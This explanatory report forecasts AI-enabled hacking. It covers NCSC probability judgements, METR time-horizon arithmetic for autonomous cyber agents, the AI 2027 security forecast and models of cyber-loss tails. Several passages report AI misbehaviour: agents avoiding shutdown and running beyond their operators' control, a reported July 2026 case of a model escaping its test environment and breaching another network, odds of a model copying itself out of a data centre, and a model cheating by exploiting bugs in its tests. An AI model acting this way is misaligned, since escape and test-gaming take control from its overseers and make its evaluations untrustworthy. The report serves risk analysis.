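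Outsiders might not learn of a real case. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the work in 2025 because the hackers were using its service, but no supplier would see the activity if a state ran its own copy of a model on its own computers. A victim can see how fast an attack moves but can't easily tell whether somebody approved each stage. A scorer who counted only public cases might therefore mark the forecast correct even though the event had already happened.

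Forecasters can avoid most of this by deciding in advance how a forecast will be judged, and by forecasting what AI can do separately from how attackers will use it. The NCSC could have given one probability that AISI would report, by the end of 2027, an agent taking over a defended cyber range from outside with no human input after the goal was set. It could have given another for a real attack of that kind, and named a body with access to secret intelligence to decide whether one had occurred. Defenders could also have used the gap between the two probabilities to estimate how much time they would have between a demonstration and an attack.

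### Scoring a forecast

Once someone has decided whether an event happened, the usual measure of the forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

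At 30 per cent, the middle of the range for "unlikely", the forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. The NCSC's 2025 judgement therefore scores worse than a coin toss if a judge reads its wording as covering Zero Energy, and rather well otherwise.

Even a score of 0.49 would not show that the analysts were bad at forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. If a well-calibrated analyst gives ten independent events a 30 per cent chance each, the probability that at least one happens is about 97 per cent. Six or more would be reason to suspect poor calibration, because a well-calibrated analyst would see that many only about one time in twenty.

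Even a single event is some evidence of whether the NCSC underestimates AI. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the NCSC is well calibrated and that it underestimates AI so badly that events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 60 per cent of the time. If one such event happens, the probability that the NCSC underestimates AI rises from 50 per cent to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or 67 per cent. If six out of ten happen, it rises to 87 per cent. The figure for ten events assumes that the forecasts are independent, but judgements about AI and hacking are far from independent. Most of them depend on how fast the models improve, so an analyst who misjudges the pace will get many of them wrong together.

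Average scores can also mislead. Suppose an assessment contains nine safe statements at 97 per cent, all of which come true, and one 30 per cent forecast of an event that happens. The average Brier score is (9 × 0.0009 + 0.49) ÷ 10, or about 0.05, which looks excellent. The NCSC's assessments contain so many "almost certain" judgements that it would probably earn a good average whether or not its judgement about full automation proved right. Comparing two forecasters on the same hard questions is more informative.

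The Brier score is of little use for tail risks. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 per cent. A forecaster who gives that number will score 0.0099 on average, and one who rounds it down to zero will score 0.0100. It would take well over a thousand such forecasts to tell the two apart, although only the second could lead a government to ignore the risk. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called the event impossible, but only if the event happens. Planners will never have enough results to judge forecasters of rare disasters by their record, so they have to judge the reasoning behind each forecast.

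### When the forecasters expect to be surprised

The same 2025 assessment warns that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a probability of 55 to 75 per cent. Analysts can consistently expect a surprise while judging each possible development unlikely. For example, if three independent developments each have a 30 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

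Raising all the other probabilities in the assessment in response makes sense only if the analysts had not already allowed for surprises when they chose the word "unlikely". Suppose they had not, so that 30 per cent was the chance of full automation if AI developed as expected, and suppose a surprise would raise it to 60 per cent. With a 65 per cent chance of surprise, the overall probability would be 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.60, or about 50 per cent, which is far too high to call unlikely.

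The wording suggests that the forecasters had allowed for a surprise. In 2024 the NCSC explicitly assumed no breakthrough, and in 2025 it dropped that assumption. If 30 per cent already includes the possibility of a surprise, adding more would count it twice. The reader should instead be ready to revise the figure when a surprise comes. If the chance of full automation was only 5 per cent without a surprise, it must be about 43 per cent after one for the overall figure to be 30 per cent. A planner who saw an unexpected jump in AI's hacking ability should therefore have moved to roughly 43 per cent without waiting for the next assessment.

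The warning is also a reason to favour preparations that do not depend on the details, such as backups that an attacker can't reach, and to review plans more often than the assessments appear. The analysts should not get credit for it after the fact, because they did not define a technical surprise and almost any news about AI could confirm the prediction. They could have made it testable by predicting that at least one of the developments they rated unlikely would occur by a given date.

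### The warnings of 2026

Official warnings became more urgent in 2026 and in some ways harder to check. On 22 June the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, signed a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They gave no probability and named no event that would happen in that time, so nobody can score the statement's accuracy. The agencies wanted company boards to act, and a numerical forecast might well have been less effective at prompting them. They advised connecting fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, tightening access and rehearsing for incidents, and acknowledged that none of these actions was new.

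The NCSC's third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028 and again uses the probability yardstick. According to *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026), the analysts think it highly likely that by 2028 AI will be a routine part of hacking by governments, including those of Russia and China. They expect attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and scale existing techniques, with people still directing most of the work rather than handing whole attacks to autonomous systems.

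This claim is weaker than the 2025 one. A few fully automated attacks would have contradicted the earlier judgement, but attackers could carry out dozens by 2028 without contradicting this one, as long as they still used AI "mainly" in other ways. The forecast date is also later. Forecasters who keep predicting that people will stay in charge for another year or two will be right until the prediction fails, and their record of success would give no warning of that failure.

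The NCSC's Annual Review, published on 3 November 2026, contains a more specific forecast. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks it highly likely (80 to 90 per cent) that ransomware criminals or states will have used AI-powered malware against the country's critical infrastructure by the end of 2028. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. How bold the forecast is depends on what "AI-powered" means. The NCSC had already said in January 2024 that ransomware groups were using AI to help with coding, so the forecast adds little if it counts malware that AI helped to write. It is much bolder if the malware has to use a model to make decisions during the attack.

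The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, went further in his speech on the review. In The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), he warned that there could well be an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He blamed old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find at a new scale, and said AI had not created new ways to attack. The review provides a baseline for checking his warning. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 incidents and rated 80 as nationally significant. According to Constantin, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A steep rise in incidents in the next review would support Horne, provided that the NCSC counts them the same way and the increase does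 not come from better detection.

Four weeks after the review, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports, and urged organisations to reassess their risks. The result is consistent with the assessment to 2028, which concerns what attackers will mostly do, but it shows how quickly the evidence for a two-year forecast can change. A planner who had read only the November documents would already have needed to check the newer evidence.

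The NCSC's practical advice hardly changed between June and December, when it again told organisations to expose less to the internet and patch faster. An organisation that had done so in June would have been better off whether or not attacks became fully automated. Other preparations depend on whether they do. Governments have long relied on arresting hackers, imposing sanctions on them or threatening the states behind them, all of which require a responsible person within reach. If an agent can run a campaign after its operator has left or lost control of it, governments have to concentrate on finding and cutting off the computers it runs on. Building that capability takes years, so they need a better estimate than "unlikely to 2027" of when such agents will arrive.

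## Estimating when AI could run a hacking campaign alone

In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in March 2026 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ee, Rosen and colleagues guessed that AI agents able to run a whole hacking campaign would become technically feasible between 2028 and 2030. They called this a rough sketch and showed their arithmetic. Repeating it with the figures available in December 2026 gives a date more than a year earlier.

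### The threshold

According to Ee and colleagues, a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) needs both offensive and operational abilities to work without human supervision. It must be able to work through a well-defended network for weeks or longer without being caught, as a skilled intruder can. It must also keep itself going, which includes setting up and paying for the computers it runs on, coordinating many copies of itself and avoiding shutdown.

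To say how good the agent must be, they use a scale of operational capacity (OC) from RAND:

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Budget for one operation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1 | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | About 10 | Up to $1 million | Months |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups, standard operation | About 100 | Up to $10 million | About a year |
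| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operation | About 1,000 | Up to $1 billion | Years |

A HACCA must reach at least OC3, which means matching ten experienced hackers who work for several months with up to $1 million. The threshold is OC3 because attacks at that level shift from opportunistic ones to planned campaigns that can do strategic damage. Criminals at this level attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021.

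### How to measure a time horizon

The estimate relies on time horizons, a measure of AI ability from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and security, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance equals a chosen rate, usually 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself usually finishes much faster.

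The curve has the form p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b), where p is the chance of success, t the time an expert needs, H the 50 per cent horizon and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. IAPS started from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Its horizon was 6 hours 34 minutes at 50 per cent success and 55 minutes at 80 per cent, so b is about 0.7. For 99 per cent success, the curve gives about 35 seconds. That figure is only a rough illustration, since METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99 per cent horizon, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

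### The arithmetic

Ee and colleagues set the target at a horizon of one working month, or 192 hours, at 50 per cent success. GPT-5.2's horizon is 6 hours 34 minutes, so reaching the target requires log₂(192 ÷ 6.57), or 4.9, doublings. At METR's long-run average of seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach the target 34 months after December 2025, in the last quarter of 2028.

The forecast uses software tasks as a stand-in for operational abilities. For offensive abilities, it uses AISI's mid-2025 estimate of a time horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes on hacking tasks, with a doubling time of eight months. Reaching the required time horizon would take 7.2 doublings, or 57 months, which gives the second quarter of 2030.

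Different assumptions move the software date a long way:

| Assumption changed | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 7.7 | Mid-2030 |
| Six-month target instead of one month | 7.5 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling every four months instead of seven | 4.9 | Summer 2027 |
| All three | 10.3 | Spring 2029 |

A six-month target would move the hacking date to early 2032, while a four-month doubling time would bring it forward to late 2027. The doubling time matters most because it multiplies everything else, whereas a factor-of-two error in the starting horizon moves the date by only one doubling time.

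A seven-month doubling time was already a doubtful choice in March 2026. Ee and colleagues note that the best horizon in June 2024 was 11 minutes. It grew to 6 hours 34 minutes in 18 months, which is 5.2 doublings, or one every three and a half months. Their rate included the slower growth of earlier years. If they had used the recent pace, their estimate would have been 2027.

### The estimate with newer measurements

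METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the length is measured at the usual 50 per cent success rate and a week is 40 hours, tasks that take a working month are 2.3 doublings away.

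AISI also cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from 8 months to 4.7 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of even the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, although AISI had limited how much text it could process. The longest of them takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests no longer show where the model's limit is. Twelve hours is therefore a guess at its horizon for 80 per cent success, a stricter standard than IAPS used.

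The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a more cautious starting point, from a separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, have a time horizon of about three hours at 50 per cent success, and time horizons are doubling every 5.7 months.

| Measurement | Starting horizon | Doubling time | One working month reached |
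|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, software | 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| METR, software | About 40 h, November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2027 |
| IAPS, hacking | 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| Lyptus, hacking | About 3 h, February 2026 | 5.7 months | End of 2028 |
| AISI, hacking | 12 h (assumed), May 2026 | 4.7 months | Late 2027 |

The new figures make the software date about 15 months earlier and the hacking date between 16 months and two and a half years earlier. A HACCA needs both sets of abilities, so the estimate for when one could exist should be the later of the two dates. That date was 2030 in the original figures, so "2028 to 2030" is a misleading way to state the result. In the new figures, it is between late 2027 and the end of 2028.

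### Whether the trend will continue

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an article on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Companies could expand this training quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it had become a large part. The argument is reasonable, but growth had not slowed by November 2026. A doubling every 3.6 months is the tenfold yearly growth that the article described. Even if growth immediately fell back to its pre-2024 rate of threefold a year, METR's software horizon would reach a working month in spring 2028.

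Experienced forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the best software horizon at the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November result is close to the top of her range.

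The measurements are getting worse as the models improve. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because, as METR (2026) reported, it often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three possible results: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At the current pace, the lowest result would put a working month about 15 months away, while the highest would mean that the model had already passed it. METR did not consider any of them robust. The cheating poses an added difficulty for a forecast about hacking, because finding and exploiting bugs in computer systems is part of the skill being forecast.

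The growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the current pace would shift the forecast date by about four months.

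*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, although difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Time horizons could therefore rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without models improving much. The doubling time of three and a half months calculated above starts from a horizon of 11 minutes in June 2024, which is within that range, so it probably overstates how fast models improved over that period. This matters less for growth since then, because horizons had already passed 30 minutes.

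### Whether test tasks stand for real operations

The 192-hour target that Ee and colleagues chose may be the weakest number in the estimate. Ten people working for three months put in 10 × 3 × 192 = 5,760 hours, thirty times as much. The smaller figure makes sense only if an agent can split a campaign into shorter pieces. For its own tasks, METR likewise counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

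Much of an intrusion does split up this way. According to average times IAPS collected from security companies, attackers typically need about 48 minutes to move from the first machine to a second, 11 hours to try to take control of the whole network, and three days to copy data out. Well-defended targets take longer. The judgement that connects these pieces, such as when to lie low and what to do if a defender notices something, does not split up. If the whole campaign were one indivisible task, it would be 7.2 doublings away by METR's latest figures, in early 2029. So a thirtyfold error in the target would shift the forecast by about a year and a half.

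Judgement is also where current models are weakest. In an experiment described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard the group expects of its employees.

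Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies. He calculated that, at 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the same gap applied to hacking and stayed constant, it would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

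Hacking probably resembles the tests more than research does. An intruder learns at once whether a password works or a program runs, and models improve fastest on tasks with that kind of clear result. But an attacker trying to stay hidden may not learn of a mistake until the defenders act. AISI's hacking tasks don't test the ability to stay hidden, and its cyber ranges are only simulations.

Some evidence also comes from real networks. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, reports that in July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment, found previously unknown flaws and broke into another organisation's working network, all without human direction. This came closer than the 2025 espionage campaign to the full automation that the NCSC had rated unlikely. But it was a single intrusion, and a HACCA would have to keep operating for weeks or months against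 people trying to stop it.

### Whether the slowest skill sets the date

If a HACCA needs every skill on the list, it cannot exist until AI has all of them. Ee and colleagues acknowledge this and name three skills that the tests don't cover well: staying hidden for long periods, coordinating many agents, and changing strategy against an opponent who responds. Suppose each skill has a 50 per cent chance of being good enough by the end of 2028. The chance that all three are is 12.5 per cent if they develop independently, and 50 per cent if they all become good enough at the same time. The actual chance is probably in between, because better general models tend to be better at all three.

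The estimated date could be too early because, according to one of their footnotes, horizons for operating a computer through its screen, as a person does, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, though they double at a similar rate. Closing that gap would take 5.3 to 6.6 more doublings. At seven months each, the date for software would move from late 2028 to between late 2031 and late 2032. At METR's latest pace, it would move from July 2027 to the first half of 2029. Hackers can do much of their work by typing commands, which models handle well, but an agent that has to open accounts and rent computers will encounter many websites designed for people.

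A person can supply a skill the agent lacks, though. A criminal could open the accounts and pay the bills while the agent carries out the intrusion. Such an agent would not count as a HACCA but might do almost as much damage. The skill that AI develops last therefore matters most once an agent has escaped its operator's control and has nobody to help it. A ministry preparing for more frequent and more skilled attacks should plan around the earlier dates, when agents could carry out intrusions with human help.

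### Whether cheap attempts can replace reliability

An attacker who can try again at little cost doesn't need a reliable agent. Ee and colleagues suggest using the expected cost per success, the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $20 and works 5 per cent of the time, a success costs $400 on average, and 50 attempts give a 92 per cent chance of at least one. The danger could therefore arrive earlier than the horizons indicate if running the models becomes cheaper.

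Some steps allow only one attempt, because a failure alerts the defenders. Suppose a campaign has ten steps and an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one on any attempt. With one attempt per step, it succeeds in about one in a thousand campaigns. With five independent attempts per step, it succeeds 73 per cent of the time. If two of the ten steps allow only one attempt, the success rate drops to 19 per cent.

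Even that overstates the attacker's chances, because an agent's attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group, so it raises the share of tasks solved from a half to at most two-thirds. An agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time, however often it retried each one.

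Attackers can get around this by changing the target. A ransomware group doesn't care which company it robs, so it can send agents against thousands until it finds some whose defences they can get past using only the skills they're good at. A state that wants the plans of one submarine can't switch targets. Being able to repeat attacks easily should therefore hasten opportunistic crime much more than attacks on specific, well-defended targets.

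### The security forecast in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Its security supplement, Dean (2025), *Security Forecast*, gives dates for its predictions about hacking, which rely much more on judgement than the IAPS estimate does. Dean extended the trend in AI scores on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, until AI would solve them all. Beyond that point, he assumed that hacking ability would grow in line with AI's contribution to AI research, which is itself a forecast.

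For other questions, Dean polled security professionals at two workshops, receiving 27 answers in November 2024 and about ten in January 2025. In the larger poll, 78 per cent agreed that a state would probably steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030. The respondents were few and had all chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so the result indicates little more than opinion in that circle. Dean also adjusted the answers to fit his scenario. The smaller group gave a 41.5 per cent chance that a giant data centre would meet the highest security standard before 2028, but in his timeline the leading American company protects its models to that standard around the end of 2027. Because the timeline is a scenario, not every entry in it is a forecast.

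His "hacking horizon" is the length of task that takes a top team of five a given time and that AI solves half the time. The table shows his figures for the leading American company's best internal model, with the doubling time they imply:

| Date | Hacking horizon | Speed-up of AI research | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | 1.05× | |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 1.3× | 5.2 months |
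| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2× | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 5× | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 25× | 1 month |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 1,000× | 2 weeks |

The pace Dean predicted up to December 2026 was about right. AISI measured horizons doubling every 4.7 months, and Lyptus every 5.7. The horizons themselves are hard to compare, because Dean counts the time of a whole team and treats competition problems as easier than real hacking. His figure for research also looks accurate so far. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 that found AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic.

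Forecasts of general software ability in *AI 2027* were less accurate at first. A commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion from August 2025, pointed out that one of the scenario's curves reached a time horizon of four hours at 80 per cent success by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. GPT-5.2 reached 55 minutes in December, about two doublings short of that curve.

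Dean also put the chance that an AI could seize part of its own data centre, or copy itself out of it, at 1 per cent or less as of December 2026. His respondents thought this would take a hacking horizon of roughly a year, but they were asked about a data centre with strong security. The model that escaped in July 2026 got out of a test environment and into someone else's network, which was not one of the events he forecast. The choice of questions and the assumed level of security can both make an escape look less likely than it is.

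Dean's timeline puts AI close to the HACCA threshold by August 2027, when it can do nearly everything that ten top hackers could do in 200 hours each. METR's latest trend reaches a time horizon of one working month in July 2027. The two dates are close partly by coincidence, since METR's trend is steady and Dean's forecast depends on a sudden acceleration. The difference should show by April 2027, because the horizon would roughly double between December 2026 and April at METR's pace but grow almost fivefold in Dean's forecast. To tell the two apart, testers will need hacking tasks much longer than 12 hours, the length of the longest in AISI's set as of May 2026.

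## Putting numbers on rare and costly cyber attacks

A government that knows when capable agents might arrive still needs a separate estimate of how much damage they would do. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published two papers on estimating this damage in money. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The method suits attacks that happen every year much better than the rare attack that costs more than all the others combined.

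### The six steps

The modellers first defined scenarios that each combine an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states, on the same RAND scale that Ee and colleagues used for HACCAs. The team started with 560 possible combinations and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking power stations, as well as near-duplicates and attacks in which AI would make little difference. The nine that remained include an amateur diverting invoice payments, criminals holding small and large companies to ransom, states sabotaging electricity suppliers, and a state stealing missile designs.

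The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. It divides the chance of success further into the stages of an intrusion, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, and assumes that the attacker must complete every stage. Small gains at each stage therefore have a large combined effect. If an attack has five stages that each succeed 46 per cent of the time, about 2 per cent of attempts succeed. Raising each stage's success rate to 53 per cent about doubles that.

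The third step is to estimate the risk without AI. The team used police statistics, incident reports and security companies' figures, mostly from years when few attackers used AI. A specialist checked each scenario. To test this review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

Fourth, they chose two indicators of AI's hacking ability. Cybench is the set of competition problems that Dean also used, and BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws that companies rewarded outsiders for finding. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although two of the nine attacks start with phishing.

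The fifth step uses judgement to turn test scores into estimates of how much AI helps attackers. Nine cyber security experts worked through one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They estimated, for example, how likely an attack stage was to succeed if AI could solve a given test problem but nothing harder. For each answer they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed the answers and estimated again. Because each round required about 50 estimates per person, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. For the other eight scenarios, the model supplied all the estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

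In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. The results form a spread of possible yearly losses.

A small invented example shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
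| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Damage per success | £5m | £5m | 1 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **£50m** | **£300m** | **6** |

The damage rises sixfold even though no factor more than doubles. The breakdown also shows how much a defence would reduce the loss. For example, bringing the success rate back to 2 per cent would halve the loss to £150m.

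Uncertainty multiplies in the same way. Suppose the experts are 90 per cent confident that each of the four figures with AI is right to within a factor of two. If their errors are independent, the 90 per cent range for the total is roughly £75m to £1.2bn. If their errors all push the total in the same direction, the range widens to roughly £19m to £4.8bn. The simulation therefore takes all its values from one expert at a time, because a person who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often.

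### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers used the best AI of October 2025 than when they did not. The largest increase was in amateur phishing. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both tests. Murray and colleagues found no single factor behind the increases, and no consistent difference between how much AI helped amateurs and how much it helped experts.

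In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the tools would hinder skilled hackers. The method also produced some of the apparent reduction, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same.

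Human and AI estimates could be compared for only one scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the AI's. A minority of very high values also pulled the average of the experts' results above the middle half of the distribution. If the AI was equally cautious about the other eight scenarios, the totals for those scenarios are too low.

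The results are also dated, because their "current" AI predates the first model to finish one of AISI's cyber ranges. The figures for an AI that solves all the test problems are probably a better guide to late 2026. However, the risk models assume that attackers can get around every safeguard, and they leave out how defenders might respond.

### Why the tail resists this method

For these models, experts estimate the average damage from a successful attack, but a rare disaster can change that average even if nobody has experienced one. In the invented example, 60 attacks a year succeed at £5m each. If one success in 10,000 costs an extra £50bn, the average rises by £5m and the expected yearly loss doubles to £600m, even though such an attack would happen only about once in 167 years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses follow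 this pattern, and recommend modelling the rare, extreme losses separately.

The usual way to model it is with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by the same factor each time the loss grows tenfold. For losses of £10m and above, the chance that an incident costs more than x is (£10m ÷ x)^a, where a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail:

| Tail exponent | Chance that one incident exceeds £10bn | Average loss |
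|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.6% | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.1% | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | £30m |

Losses can't exceed what the world has to lose, so in practice an infinite average means that the average depends on the largest possible loss. With an exponent of 1, losses between £1bn and £10bn are a hundred times rarer than losses between £10m and £100m but a hundred times larger, so both groups add the same amount to the average. Each larger tenfold range also adds that amount, up to a limit that nobody has observed. With an exponent of 1.5, each tenfold range adds only about a third as much as the one before, so the average settles at a finite value.

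A £10bn loss is about 30 times more likely with an exponent of 1 than with 1.5, but a short record of losses is hardly enough to distinguish the two. If 24 incidents gave an estimate of 1.25, the 95 per cent range would run from about 0.75 to 1.75. Distinguishing the two values reliably takes around a hundred comparable incidents, and software and attackers may change before that many have occurred. Even with that many incidents, the largest losses may not follow the same curve as the smaller ones.

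### What past losses show

Researchers disagree about whether the real exponent is above or below 1. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal records lost in each data breach and found an exponent of 0.7 (±0.1) for organisations of every type and size. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found exponents below 1 for most financial losses between 2008 and 2020, and warned that such losses might be uninsurable. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used a different database and found a finite average but an infinite variance, which corresponds to an exponent between 1 and 2. It concluded that insurers can cover the risk because they can base a premium on the average.

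A newer study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), tries to make up for the shortage of disasters by using smaller events. The researchers started with a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, which included far too few recent ones to fit a curve. They therefore had an AI model search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit several organisations at once, and it found more than 150. Insurance payouts don't show the full loss because policies have deductibles and upper limits, so the researchers used the number of victims instead, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. All four known catastrophes of the period were among the ten events with the most victims, which supports the substitution, although the match was loose.

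A power law with an exponent of 0.74 fit the data best. Henderson and colleagues extended it to estimate that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would happen about once every 206 years and cost around $200bn. They found this reassuring because the insurance market has survived five natural disasters in the past 20 years that each cost more than $100bn.

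The 206-year figure is a very loose estimate. It is an average over 10,000 random resamples of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and some resamples gave extremely long intervals that pull the average up. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a MOVEit-sized event happens once every 4.2 years, and combining that rate with an exponent of 0.74 gives an interval of about 127 years. A lognormal curve, whose tail falls faster, fitted the same data slightly better, but the difference was too small to choose between the two. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

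Their figures also make the average loss look less reassuring than the single event. A $20bn loss every 28 years costs about $0.7bn a year on average, a $200bn loss every 206 years about $1bn, and a $2 trillion loss every 906 years about $2.2bn. The largest and least certain losses contribute the most to the average, as an exponent below 1 implies, so an insurer could survive the $200bn event and still have no sound basis for setting a premium.

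The historical record is another reason for caution. The fitted curve predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about once in 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1bn, the list of catastrophes contains nine events at least that large in the 28 years to 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82 per cent of the losses on the list occurred between 1998 and 2004. But those were the years of the major worms and email viruses, so anyone worried about self-spreading AI agents has less reason to dismiss them as past. A better argument for optimism is that people react to attacks, an effect that a curve fitted to small events may miss. During NotPetya, companies that heard the news switched off their computers before the malware could reach them.

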